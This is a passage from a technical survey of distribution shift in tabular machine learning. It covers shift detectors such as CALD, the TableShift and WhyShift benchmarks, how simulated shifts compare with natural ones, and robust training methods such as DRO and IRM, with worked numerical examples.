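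The measure stays well defined without overlap, but it no longer isolates a change in $p(y\mid x)$. For two classes coded 0 and 1, the distance between the label distributions at two points is the difference in their probabilities of class 1. Averaged over any pairing, this distance is at least as large as the change in the overall share of class 1. In the covariate shift example, that share falls from 50% to 28%, so the measured concept shift is at least 0.22 even though the labelling rule hasn't changed. The measure is useful for bounding a model's error, but a positive value isn't evidence that the labelling rule has changed.

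### Harmful and harmless shifts

Someone who runs a model every day mostly wants to know whether it has become less accurate. They can measure this directly with labels, but they need about 600 random labelled rows to tell an accuracy of 80% from one of 85% with a 5% risk of error each way. Two-sample tests need no labels, but they respond to any change in the features, including changes that don't reduce accuracy.

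CALD (calibrated anchor-loss disagreement), the label-free detector of Nguyen and colleagues, tries to respond only to harmful changes. It is built for tabular foundation models and works as follows:

1. Set aside some labelled training-distribution rows, called the anchor, that are not in the model's context.
2. Take a batch of 128 unlabelled test rows and record the model's predictions for them.
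3. Adjust the model's decoder, its last few layers, for 50 steps. The adjustment rewards correct predictions on the anchor and rewards contradicting the recorded predictions on the batch.
4. Record the final loss on the anchor, then restore the decoder.
5. Do the same for 50 batches from the training distribution. Raise an alarm if the test batch's anchor loss is below the lowest 5% of theirs.

If the batch resembles the anchor, changing the decoder's predictions on the batch also changes them on the anchor, so the anchor loss stays high. If the batch lies in a different part of the model's internal representation, the decoder can change its predictions there with little effect on those for the anchor, and the loss falls. An unusually low loss therefore suggests that the batch has shifted.

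Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on 14 datasets with natural shifts, using TabPFN and TabICL. They called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. The table averages their published rates separately for the seven datasets with harmful shifts and the seven without.

| Method | Alarm on harmful shift | No alarm on harmless shift |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 94% | 17% |
| Model's highest class probability | 95% | 45% |
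| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |

MMD detects nearly all the harmful shifts because it nearly always raises an alarm. CALD with TabICL does better, but it still gives a false alarm on more than two in five harmless batches. Its advantage over the model's plain confidence score comes entirely from the Adult census table, where accuracy rose by 9.4 points under the shift. On the other six harmless datasets, CALD raised no alarm 50% of the time, compared with 52% for the confidence score.

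A follow-up experiment in the same paper supports the simpler signal. Nguyen and colleagues measured how far average confidence on the batch fell below the average probability of the correct class on ordinary rows, and proposed raising an alarm only if both this drop and CALD indicated a problem. With TabPFN, CALD alone detected 80% of harmful shifts and raised no alarm on 50% of harmless ones. Requiring both signals changed these figures to 77% and 83%. The confidence drop alone reached 97% and 76%, without adjusting the decoder.

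Confidence is a useful signal only if it falls where the model's error rate rises. In the curved example from the covariate shift section, the linear model's confidence rises along with its error rate, so a monitor based on confidence would raise no alert while half of the model's predictions were wrong.

CALD has a guarantee against false alarms, but only for batches with no shift at all. With 50 calibration batches, the probability of an alarm is at most

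$$0.05+\tfrac{1}{51}=7.0\%$$

In trials without shift, the measured rates averaged 6.4% to 6.8%. The guarantee requires settings chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover the main results, for which Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each dataset using batches they knew to be shifted. A single fixed learning rate gave nearly the same detection on average but did clearly worse on a few datasets.

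The proof that CALD's anchor loss falls under shift applies only to severe shifts, where the model represents the test rows almost independently of the anchor. The proof's condition failed on all ten datasets on which it was estimated, although the mechanism behind the proof appeared on nine of them. CALD's success on moderate shifts is therefore an experimental finding that the theory makes plausible but does not prove.

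Harmless shifts can still cause alarms, as Nguyen and colleagues found in a two-feature test. They moved the rows along the class boundary, which is a covariate shift that leaves the correct rule unchanged. CALD stayed close to chance when the rows moved 0.7 standard deviations, but it raised alarms when they moved 2.1. Accuracy depends on whether rows move into regions where the model makes mistakes, and CALD can't locate those regions without labels.

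When only the class frequencies changed, CALD detected the label shift well on seven of ten datasets. It missed the shift on the bank marketing and diabetes tables, where the classes have such similar features that new frequencies hardly change $p(x)$. On the tenth, a small heart disease table, it gave high scores even without a shift. Accuracy barely changed in these tests, so most of the alarms were false by the paper's standard. But an alarm is still useful when, as in the base example, a label shift leaves accuracy unchanged while the lowest achievable error falls to less than half the old rule's error.

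## What simulated shifts do and do not predict about real tables

Experimenters know the cause of a simulated shift because they choose it. Shifts between real states, hospitals or years usually mix several causes in unknown proportions, so a model that performs well under simulated shifts may not do so under natural ones. Much of the evidence on natural shifts comes from TableShift and WhyShift, two 2023 collections of real tables whose findings seem at first to contradict each other.

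### Two collections of natural shifts

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) covers 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks drawn from US surveys, hospital records, credit files and a tutoring website. In each task, the training and test rows come from different groups. In the diabetes task, for instance, models are trained on white non-Hispanic people and tested on everyone else. The paper compares 19 methods, trying 100 settings of each and keeping the most accurate on rows from the training distribution. Boosted trees lost 1.3 points of accuracy on the income task and 34.5 points when predicting pupils' answers at new schools. Their losses on the other tasks fell between these.

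These figures don't show how much accuracy models lose under a typical shift. Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks on which tuned boosted trees had a statistically significant gap, and when several ways to split a table seemed plausible, they chose the one with the largest gap. For sepsis, splitting by hospital produced no gap, so they split patients by time spent in intensive care.

Liu and colleagues built WhyShift from five tables. Three come from the US census and cover income, public health insurance and changes of address. The other two cover traffic accidents and taxi rides. They trained models on data from one place or year and tested them on another, which gave 169 natural pairs. They ran 22 methods with 200 settings each and used DISDE, the decomposition described in the previous section, to estimate how much of each drop in performance came from a change in the labelling rule.

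### One simulated shift beside six natural ones

Liu and colleagues found that concept shift caused most of the losses in their natural pairs, so they simulated a covariate shift for comparison. They split Californian census rows at age 25, drew 80% of the training rows from the younger group, and reversed the proportions for the test rows. The table compares this simulation with the six natural pairs they chose to display. Losses are for the best XGBoost model. $R^2$ is the share of variation in test accuracy explained by a linear fit on training-distribution accuracy, across all methods and settings.

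| Shift | Accuracy lost, points | Share from the rule | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, younger to older (simulated) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |
| Insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
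| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |

The 0% in the first row shows that DISDE works as intended, because age is one of the model's columns and selecting people by age can't change the labelling rule. Some of the 11.2 points probably comes from harder rows rather than a worse model, since few people under 25 earn more than $50,000, so predicting "no" for them is nearly always right.

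The simulated shift reduced accuracy about as much as the move from California to Puerto Rico did. Choosing the model with the best training-distribution accuracy was a good strategy in the simulation, but that accuracy was a poor guide to choosing a model for Puerto Rico.

The noise-free version of the rotation example shows why. The features follow $N((0,0),I)$, and the old boundary is a vertical line through the centre. Each model is another line through the centre, at some angle to the old boundary. We then apply either a covariate shift, which stretches the cloud of points to twice its length along the old boundary, or a concept shift, which turns the boundary by 30 degrees.

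| Model's angle from old boundary | Training error | Test error, cloud stretched | Test error, boundary turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 5.6% | 10.8% | 11.1% or 22.2% |
| 20° | 11.1% | 20.0% | 5.6% or 27.8% |
| 60° | 33.3% | 41.1% | 16.7% or 50.0% |

The more accurate model stays more accurate under the covariate shift, but under the concept shift the result depends on whether the model happens to tilt towards the new boundary. Averaged over both directions, the models at 10 and 20 degrees have the same test error, 16.7%, so training accuracy doesn't help choose between them, though it still separates them from the model at 60 degrees. $R^2$ therefore depends on how many poor models a study includes as well as on the shift.

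The WhyShift results fit this explanation but are weak evidence for it. They compare only five pairs where a change in the rule caused most of the loss with two where it didn't. Among those five, a larger share of loss from the rule change doesn't go with a lower $R^2$. The taxi pair has both the largest share and the highest $R^2$.

Among pairs that lost more than 8 points, Liu and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to concept shift in 80% of cases in their introduction, but in 87.2% in a later passage. Both passages put the number of such pairs at 169, but that is the number of all natural pairs, at least one of which lost only 6.4 points. The real count was probably smaller, because no whole number out of 169 gives 87.2%, while 41 out of 47 does, and 33 out of 47 gives the 70.2% that the paper reports for a stricter threshold.

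Both percentages describe pairs with large losses, and 153 of the 169 pairs come from a single US census survey. Natural shifts between demographic groups can be quite different. On five tables common in fairness research, Liu and colleagues trained XGBoost on the largest group, such as white men, and tested it on the smallest, such as non-white women. Relative regret was small, which suggests that the rule was much the same in both groups.

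### Why TableShift found a straight line

Gardner and colleagues instead reported a linear trend between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy on the test distribution, with a correlation of 0.81 ($R^2$ = 0.66) across all tasks and methods. They concluded that improving a model's accuracy on the training distribution is likely to improve its accuracy under shift. They also found that the shift gap was larger where class frequencies had changed more, with a correlation of about 0.7.

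The correlation of 0.81 pools 15 tasks, and some tasks are easier than others for any model. A classifier that ignores the features and always predicts the more common training class produces as strong a trend as the 19 methods did. Its accuracy follows from the class frequencies that Gardner and colleagues publish. On sepsis it scores 98.8% on the training distribution and 92.5% on the test distribution, and on hospital readmission it scores 58.4% and 50.6%. Across all 15 tasks, the correlation between its two accuracies is 0.84.

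Many of the tested models apparently were such classifiers. The last column counts the methods whose published accuracies equal those of the constant classifier to three decimal places:

| Task | Class 1, training to test | Constant classifier's accuracy | Methods that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity loans (HELOC) | 25.5% to 56.9% | 74.5% to 43.1% | 8 of 12 |
| Childhood lead | 2.9% to 8.0% | 97.1% to 92.0% | 12 of 12 |
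| Sepsis | 1.2% to 7.5% | 98.8% to 92.5% | 11 of 12 |
| Death in hospital | 8.5% to 12.4% | 91.5% to 87.6% | 11 of 17 |

A constant classifier's shift gap equals the change in class frequency, so the link between the two follows from arithmetic. Choosing splits for their large gaps strengthens this link, because on tasks like these it favours splits where the class frequencies differ most.

Analyzing each task separately removes the effect of pooling. For the nine methods without robust training, the published accuracies give an $R^2$ of 0.90 on food stamps, 0.51 on public insurance, 0.38 on income and 0.03 on voting. The voting figure is mostly noise, because the training-distribution test set had only 520 rows. On HELOC, the ranking partly reverses. CatBoost was 1.8 points less accurate than the constant classifier on the training distribution and 15.1 points more accurate on the test distribution.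 TableShift's tasks therefore vary about as much as WhyShift's pairs, and the overall trend is no basis for choosing a model for a particular table.

Gardner and colleagues also state that accuracy on the training distribution and the change in class frequency together explain 99% of the variance in test accuracy. Repeating their regression for CatBoost on the 15 tasks gives 74%. The result is 99% only if the regression has no intercept and its fit is measured against zero instead of the average accuracy, which is probably how they got the published figure.

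They found no clear relation between the gap and concept shift, but their measure of concept shift couldn't have revealed one because it never uses the test labels. It compares a network's internal activations on the two sets of features, so in the rotation example it would be zero at every angle. They report a 0.99 correlation between this measure and their measure of covariate shift, but that correlation comes from two intensive-care tables with values above 40 billion, whereas no other table has a value above 14 million.

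The same changes may also have different names in the two collections. TableShift records any change in class frequency as label shift, whatever caused it. DISDE, as the previous section showed, counts even a pure label shift as a change of rule. In TableShift's public insurance task, 22.4% of people without disabilities are covered, compared with 63.6% of people with them. Disability can qualify a person for public insurance in the US, so the labelling rule almost certainly differs between the groups. TableShift's figures show a large label shift, but a decomposition like WhyShift's would probably show a large concept shift.

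### Nine foundation models on three tables

In July 2026, Loza and colleagues tested nine tabular foundation models, with default settings and five random seeds, on three TableShift tables: HELOC, childhood lead and voting. ROC-AUC was usually lower on the test distribution, with gaps of 0.003 to 0.060. The largest losses were on childhood lead.

Gaps of this size are hard to tell from noise. The HELOC test set from the training distribution has 278 rows, about 71 of them in class 1. For a ROC-AUC of 0.72, in the middle of the reported range, the standard formula gives a standard error of 0.038, or a 95% interval of about ±0.07. The childhood lead test set has 1,476 rows, but only about 43 of the children have high lead levels, so its standard error is also about 0.04. Even the largest gap in the study is only about one and a half standard errors. Loza and colleagues report only the spread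 across seeds, which leaves out this uncertainty because every run is scored on the same rows. For the same reason, declines by nine models on one table are not independent evidence.

TableShift splits the HELOC table by a risk estimate from an outside company, training on applicants above 63 and testing on those below. This selects borrowers by a feature, and the default rate changes as a result. The split has been described as a label shift, but a strict label shift can't change the ROC-AUC of a fixed scorer. If the estimate remains a column, the training and test supports don't overlap. If it is removed, the split may also change the labelling rule, because applicants who look alike in the remaining columns can carry different risks.

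The study concludes that label shift matters most to these models, but HELOC, its only table with label shift, is among the tables with the smallest losses. It also finds that pretraining on real data doesn't improve robustness, but its model groups can't test this because they don't separate real from synthetic pretraining. The "real-world" group includes Google's TabFM, which the paper describes as trained on synthetic datasets, and the TabPFN models, a family that also began with synthetic pretraining. The "mixed" group consists of Mitra, whose pretraining mixes two kinds of synthetic generator. The study gives no sign that foundation models are immune to shift, but it has too little data to rank them by robustness.

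### New dates and new groups

*Beyond IID* (2026) presents BeyondArena, the benchmark from the first section, which covers many more tables. Its curators examined 1,128 datasets and kept 142, splitting each according to how a practitioner would use the model. An analyst who looks for fraud among past transactions can test on a random sample of them. An analyst who wants to stop fraud as it happens needs a temporal split, with test rows that come after the training rows. A model meant for new hospitals needs a grouped split, with no hospital in both the training and test sets.

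The wrong split can change which model appears best. On two grouped tables, the curators replaced the grouped split with a random one and compared the model rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings. The value was 0.49 on one table, where about a quarter of model pairs changed order, and 0.60 on the other, where about a fifth did.

In a regression on the tables' properties, only size and grouped splits had a significant effect on how well the best tabular foundation model ranked. Foundation models had initially appeared to do worse than tuned conventional models on temporal tables as well as grouped ones, but they struggle with large tables, and 57% of the temporal tables have more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the rest. Several of the paper's authors also develop TabPFN or TabICL, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate the foundation models' weaknesses.

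BeyondArena compares models, so it doesn't show how much accuracy they lose or which kind of shift causes the loss. It does point to a weakness in simulations that resample a single table. If the same hospital supplies both the training rows and the reweighted test rows, a model can rely on patterns specific to that hospital when tested. Holding out whole hospitals before resampling their rows for the test set avoids this.

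### How well simulated tests have predicted natural ones

The largest comparison of simulated and natural shifts used photographs. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They used each model's accuracy without shift to predict its accuracy under shift, then subtracted the prediction from the actual accuracy under shift. They called the difference effective robustness. This measure keeps a model from looking robust just because it is more accurate overall.

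Models' effective robustness on artificially altered images was a poor guide to their effective robustness on a newly collected set of photographs. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions such as blur, noise and fake snow, and −0.05 for adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations chosen to fool the model.

The results of Taori and colleagues partly support the idea that well-chosen corruptions predict better than an average over many, since brightness changes and Gaussian blur were more predictive than most corruptions. But training on images altered in those ways helped models little on new datasets, so a predictive corruption isn't necessarily a useful one to train on. DeepAugment, which trains on images altered in more varied ways, did better. Combined with a similar method, it had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions.

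Shifts in tables may well be harder to handle than shifts in images. Blurring a photograph doesn't change its correct label, and human reviewers had checked the labels of the natural test images, so a model that handled every image well could have done well on both the blurred and the natural images. If the labelling rule changes between two states, no model can be right in both. Measuring effective robustness also requires a clear trend to compare models against. On the newly collected photographs, a line fitted to the ordinary models had an $R^2$ of 1.00 to two decimal places, while the $R^2$ for WhyShift's accident pair is 0.04.

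There is less evidence for tables, and it is mixed. Drift-Resilient TabPFN gained much more accuracy on synthetic tables than on real ones, so the synthetic results showed the right direction of the effect but greatly exaggerated its size. The earlier test on American and British cancer patients is more favourable to simulation, but it used real British data about some features, and a developer may not have such data.

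Successive rows in SEA are uncorrelated, which can also distort comparisons between methods. A program that repeats the last label it saw is right 56% of the time on a SEA stream with 32% of rows in one class, but 90% of the time on a stream where the class stays the same from one row to the next nine times in ten. A method that relies on recent labels can therefore look mediocre on SEA and excellent on real data, even if it is no better than other methods at following a change of rule.

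A NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, *Evaluating robustness of tabular models under meta-features based shifts*, tries to make simulated tests more realistic when no test rows are available. It uses two procedures based on meta-features, which are summary statistics of a whole dataset. One searches for a split of the existing table that makes chosen meta-features differ as much as possible between the two parts. The other uses an evolutionary algorithm to generate a dataset whose meta-features match those of the expected test data.

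Searching for a demanding split is a reasonable stress test, but it can only find shifts that exist within the table. A Californian table has no data on how education relates to income in Puerto Rico, so no split of its rows can reproduce that relationship. Matching summary statistics doesn't solve this either, because the rule linking features to class can change without changing the feature distribution or the class frequencies, as in the rotation example. A meta-feature that links the features to the class would reveal the change, but computing it for the test distribution requires labels from that distribution.

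### What a simulated result supports

Simulation is still useful for questions that can't be answered with natural data. The best achievable error on a real table is unknown, so a ten-point drop in performance might come from a bad model or from harder rows. Real shifts also change several factors at once, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge. In a simulation, researchers can change one factor alone, vary the strength of that change and repeat the test a thousand times, whereas Puerto Rico provides only one real example.

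Simulation is especially useful for finding counterexamples. One simulated covariate shift that ruins a tree ensemble refutes the claim that tree ensembles withstand covariate shift. Simulations in which they do well would not establish the claim for real tables, however many there were, because they might all share a property that real tables lack. For example, causal theory predicts that some features remain reliable across places, and a simulation can satisfy the theory's assumptions exactly. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) found that those assumptions are unlikely to hold in the real tables it studied, where causal techniques gave no usable advantage.

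Before applying a simulated result to a real table, it is worth checking the following:

1. **The factor that stayed fixed.** A large-sample check should confirm it. If rows moved and kept their labels, the result is about concept shift, whatever the test is called.
2. **The reason to expect the same shift in use.** This might be a known cause, such as a new advertising campaign or a new measuring device, or a small set of labelled test rows. Without either, the result shows only that a failure is possible.
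3. **The strength.** A loss of ten points in simulation predicts a loss of ten points in use only if the real shift is equally strong and affects the same region. The order of the models is also uncertain until it holds at several strengths.
4. **The shape of the true rule.** In the curved example from the covariate shift section, trees beat the linear model, and with a straight rule they lost to it. A ranking that reverses like this reflects the experimenter's choice of rule.
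5. **Two reference scores.** The best achievable error separates harder rows from a worse model, and the constant classifier's accuracy shows whether a model has learned anything at all.
6. **The origin of the method.** If its developers trained or tuned it on the same kind of generator that produced the test, good results are weak evidence for any other data.
7. **At least one natural split.** The test should hold out whatever will be new in use, such as a later year or an unseen hospital, and have enough rows of the rarer class to measure the gap. If the simulated and natural results disagree, the natural result is the better guide to that particular use, and the simulation can help to find out why.

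## Robust learners: what each is built to withstand and what it achieved

Most corrections in the earlier sections need rows from the test distribution. Robust learners prepare a model for shift before those rows are available. Some train for the worst case in a set of possible distributions, and others look for relationships that hold in every group of training rows. In both cases, the developer has to guess what kind of shift will occur.

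### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training rows. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the highest average loss over a set $\mathcal B$ of distributions near the training one:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal B}\ \mathbb E_Q[\ell_\theta(x,y)]$$

DRO methods differ mainly in the choice of $\mathcal B$, which researchers call the ambiguity set.

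CVaR DRO, named after conditional value at risk, considers every subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the training distribution. No row's weight $w$ can then exceed $1/\alpha$, and the worst-case loss is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\max_{0\le w\le 1/\alpha,\ \mathbb E[w]=1}\mathbb E_{\text{train}}[w\,\ell]=\min_\eta\left\{\eta+\tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb E_{\text{train}}[\max(\ell-\eta,0)]\right\}$$

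This is the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of rows with the highest loss. Chi-squared DRO limits the average squared change in the weights, $\mathbb E[(w-1)^2]\le\rho$. If every weight stays positive under this limit, the worst-case loss equals the mean loss plus $\sqrt\rho$ times the standard deviation of the loss.

Group DRO needs a column that assigns each row to a group. As Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define it, the method minimises the loss of the worst group:

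$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb E[\ell_\theta(x,y)\mid g]$$

This covers any new mixture of the same groups, because the loss of a mixture can't exceed that of its worst member.

The table applies these objectives to three models, assuming that all rows in a group have the same loss:

| | Share of rows | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in group A | 60% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
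| Loss in group B | 25% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Loss in group C | 10% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Loss in group D | 5% | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Average loss | | **0.325** | 0.330 | 0.400 |
| CVaR, $\alpha=20\%$ | | 0.725 | **0.600** | 0.700 |
| Chi-squared, $\rho=1$ | | 0.559 | **0.521** | 0.573 |
| Group DRO | | 1.00 | 1.10 | **0.80** |

For model 1, the worst fifth of the rows consists of all of D, all of C and a fifth of B, so the CVaR is

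$$\frac{0.05\cdot1.0+0.10\cdot0.8+0.05\cdot0.3}{0.20}=0.725$$

Ordinary training selects model 1, CVaR and chi-squared DRO select model 2, and group DRO selects model 3. Model 3 has a lower loss than model 1 on 5% of the rows and a higher loss on 85%.

A large network can fit every training row, so every group's training loss falls close to zero and group DRO has almost no difference in loss between groups to balance. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combine group DRO with a stronger penalty on the parameters or early stopping.

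The uncertainty set in Wasserstein DRO contains every distribution reachable by moving the training rows a limited distance, rather than by reweighting them. In common versions, each row keeps its label when it moves, so the set includes the translated data described earlier, which is a concept shift.

### Sets that are too small or too large

If an uncertainty set is too small, it leaves out the shift that occurs. With $\alpha=50\%$, CVaR can at most double a row's weight, so a group with 5% of the training rows can reach only 10% of the total weight. Preparing for a rise to 50% requires an $\alpha$ of 10% or less.

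That $\alpha$ is already much too small for a table as noisy as the base example, where the optimal rule misclassifies 15.9% of the rows. If we pair each of these rows with a correctly classified row at the same point, the pairs make up 31.7% of the table and contain both classes equally at every point. No model can achieve a lower log-loss on the paired rows than a constant prediction of 50%. For any $\alpha$ up to 31.7%, the model with the lowest CVaR therefore predicts 50% everywhere.

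Wasserstein sets have the same problem. If each row of the base example can move by a distance $\varepsilon$, the worst case moves the two classes towards each other, and the best linear model's log-odds shrink from $2x_1$ to $2(1-\varepsilon)x_1$. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, the probability of class 1 at $x_1=0.5$ falls from 73% to 62%. Covering the laboratory machine that reads one unit high requires $\varepsilon=1$. A set that large also contains a distribution in which the two classes coincide, so the model again predicts 50% everywhere.

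Real models show milder versions of this. Namkoong, in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, reports that a DRO model trained on Californian census data had low accuracy even in California, and that its worst-case distribution didn't resemble any real state. In another test, training boosted trees on the worst-case distribution from a DRO method improved accuracy in the worst of 50 states but greatly reduced overall accuracy across the states.

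The usual remedy is to restrict the set of shifts to plausible ones. Group DRO does this with known groups. Another method reweights by features alone, so that rows with the same features get the same weight and the worst case can't consist of noisy labels. Developers can restrict the set further, to shifts in the few columns they expect to change. Namkoong found that performance depended heavily on the choice of columns.

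Results on other kinds of data don't identify a best set either. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) found Wasserstein DRO the weakest of its baselines, possibly because moving examples outside the training support produces overly extreme cases. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) found that Wasserstein DRO had the lowest classification error of any single method on corrupted photographs, but it was not the strongest on a dataset of human preferences between texts.

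### What happens to the boundary

If only $p(x)$ changes and the model can represent the true rule, DRO over the features doesn't move the boundary. It matters when the model is misspecified or a region has few training rows. In the earlier parabola example, $x_2>x_1^2$, suppose 95% of the training rows are on the right and 5% on the left. An ordinary linear model misclassifies about 4% of the right-hand rows and 53% of the left-hand ones. With the two sides as groups, group DRO fits a nearly horizontal line that misclassifies about 24% of each.

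Group DRO lowers the error from 51% to 24% if the test distribution reverses the two shares, but raises it from 6% to 24% if nothing changes. Importance weighting would reach 6% in the reversed case, but it requires the test features. A tree or a network could fit both sides, and group DRO would then mainly give more weight to the few rows on the left.

For label shift, group DRO can use the classes as its groups. Suppose class 1 makes up 10% of the training rows in the base example, which puts the ordinary boundary at $x_1=1.10$. Group DRO moves the boundary to 0, where both classes have the same error rate, so the overall error is 15.9% whatever the class frequencies in the test data. The ordinary boundary has an error of 7.0% at the training frequencies and 27.9% when the classes are balanced.

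Adversarial label-shift training is a less extreme version that covers only a limited range of class frequencies. If class 1 could make up between 5% and 25% of the test rows, the worst case is 25%, and the boundary moves to 0.55. When class 1 makes up 25% of the rows, the error falls from 14.8% to 12.7%, but it rises slightly at the original 10%.

Concept shift is harder because, when the boundary rotates and the features stay the same, the training data contain no information about the angle. Without label noise, rotations of $t$ and $t+180$ degrees give every row opposite labels, so any rule's error rates in the two cases add up to 100%. Averaged over all angles, every rule is wrong half the time. A method built for rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction can only keep the old boundary and become less confident near it.

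### Methods that look for stable relationships

Invariance methods try to withstand a narrower form of concept shift. They need training rows from several domains, such as hospitals or years, and they assume that whatever differs between these domains is what will change next. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, state the underlying principle, which is to find a subset of the features for which the class distribution given those features is the same in every domain.

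Let $R_e$ be the average loss in domain $e$. Four common methods add different penalties to the total loss:

- Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation of the features on which the same final classifier is optimal in every domain. Its practical version penalises $\left(\frac{d}{dw}R_e(w f)\big|_{w=1}\right)^2$, which is zero if rescaling the model's log-odds $f$ slightly would not reduce the loss in domain $e$.
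- VReX penalises the variance of $R_e$ across domains.
- DANN trains a domain classifier on the network's internal representation and rewards the network when that classifier fails.
- CORAL penalises differences between the domains' covariance matrices in that representation.

Suppose two equally frequent classes centre on $(1,c)$ and $(-1,-c)$, with variance 1 in each direction. The log-odds are then $2x_1+2c\,x_2$. Let $c$ be 1 in one training domain, 0.5 in the other and −1 in the test domain. The first feature is reliable because its coefficient is the same in all three domains, but the second feature's coefficient changes sign in the test domain.

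| Rule | Error, $c=1$ | Error, $c=0.5$ | Error in test, $c=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_1+1.5x_2>0$ | 8.1% | 13.6% | 42.1% |
| $x_1>0$ | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

A model that uses only $x_1$ makes all four penalties zero. It loses about five points of accuracy in training and gains 26 in the test domain. If $c$ had been 0.75 in the test domain, within the range already seen, the same model would have lost five points there too. If the relationship between $x_1$ and the class had changed, the penalties would have given no protection.

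DANN and CORAL make domains look alike, which can do harm when class frequencies differ between domains because it removes a real difference. If class 1 makes up 20% of one domain and 60% of another, a model whose predictions have the same distribution in both must have error rates in the two domains that add up to at least 40%.

Goddard and Xiang prove no general guarantee of good test performance, and point out that none is possible without assumptions that link the environments. Their own method covers some cases in which the labelling rule itself changes, provided unlabelled test rows are available. It needs a feature that the class affects in a stable way. Suppose that at some value of $x_1$ this feature averages 3 in class 1 and 1 in class 0. If it averages 2.5 among the test rows there, the probability of class 1 must be

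$$\frac{2.5-1}{3-1}=75\%$$

This resembles black box shift estimation, carried out separately at each point. It beat the standard and invariance-based methods compared in Goddard and Xiang's experiments on simulations and measurements from a laboratory light tunnel. It can't recover the rotation, where no feature distribution changes.

The table matches each family to the shifts it can withstand:

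| Method | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR and chi-squared DRO | yes, if the set is large enough and labels aren't too noisy | yes, under the same conditions | only changes that reweighting old rows can produce |
| DRO over features | yes, including thinly covered regions | no | no |
| Wasserstein DRO | small movements, including beyond the support | not its purpose | small movements of rows with their labels |
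| Group DRO over domains | new mixtures of known domains | if the domains differ in class frequency | new mixtures of known rules |
| Group DRO over classes | no | yes, at any frequencies | no |
| Adversarial label-shift training | no | yes, within the chosen range | no |
| IRM and VReX | only if the domains already vary this way | limited | if a stable relationship exists and the domains reveal it |
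| DANN and CORAL | if aligned features still predict the class | can do harm | only if the unstable features also differ in distribution |

### Results on natural shifts

TableShift (Gardner et al.) found that no robust method consistently beat boosted trees on real tables. On average, these methods narrowed the shift gap by lowering accuracy on the training distribution, without raising it on the test distribution.

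On the food stamps task, class-based group DRO has a smaller shift gap than CatBoost (1.9 points against 2.4), but it is less accurate on both the training distribution (77.1% against 84.9%) and the test distribution (75.2% against 82.5%). The share of households receiving food stamps differs by only about three points between the two distributions, so the method's protection against label shift lowered accuracy and was hardly needed.

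On the College Scorecard task, which predicts whether a college has a low completion rate, most robust methods didn't even narrow the gap:

| Method | Training distribution | Test distribution | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 95.7% | 88.5% | 7.2 |
| Ordinary neural network | 94.7% | 84.5% | 10.2 |
| DRO (CVaR or chi-squared) | 95.0% | 86.2% | 8.8 |
| Group DRO over domains | 94.4% | 82.9% | 11.5 |
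| Group DRO over classes | 92.8% | 81.7% | 11.1 |
| Adversarial label-shift training | 93.7% | 82.6% | 11.1 |
| CORAL | 92.2% | 79.5% | 12.7 |
| DANN | 89.4% | 78.0% | 11.4 |
| VReX | 90.7% | 75.4% | 15.3 |
| IRM | 87.9% | 74.6% | 13.3 |

The test accuracies have 95% intervals of about ±2 points, so DRO's lead over the ordinary network could be noise, but VReX and IRM trail that network by too much for noise to explain. On the diabetes task, IRM, VReX and DANN have the same two accuracies to a tenth of a point, 87.3% and 82.6%, probably because all three learned to predict "no diabetes" for nearly everyone.

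Liu and colleagues found similar results in WhyShift. DRO was competitive on three of their seven main shifts and weaker on the others, and results varied widely between settings of the same method. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the study, covers 60,000 method configurations and concludes that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and the choice of settings mattered more than the ambiguity set or its radius.

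### Adapting tabular foundation models

The most favourable recent result comes from a setting that matches the method's assumptions. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) studies tables whose groups stay the same while their proportions change. In its simulation, when two majority groups supplied 90% of the labelled rows, TabPFN-3 averaged about 66% accuracy across groups, but its accuracy on the worst group fell to about 31%.

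A foundation model predicts a new row by giving attention, a set of weights, to the labelled rows in its context. In that simulation, new rows from the minority groups gave a median of only 23% of their attention to rows of their own group. The proposed method, DR-TFM, trains a small component that adjusts these weights and leaves the rest of the model alone:

1. Compute the model's internal representation of each training row.
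2. Cluster the representations within each class, and treat each cluster as a group.
3. Train the component's 8,320 parameters, 0.016% of the model, with group DRO over these groups.

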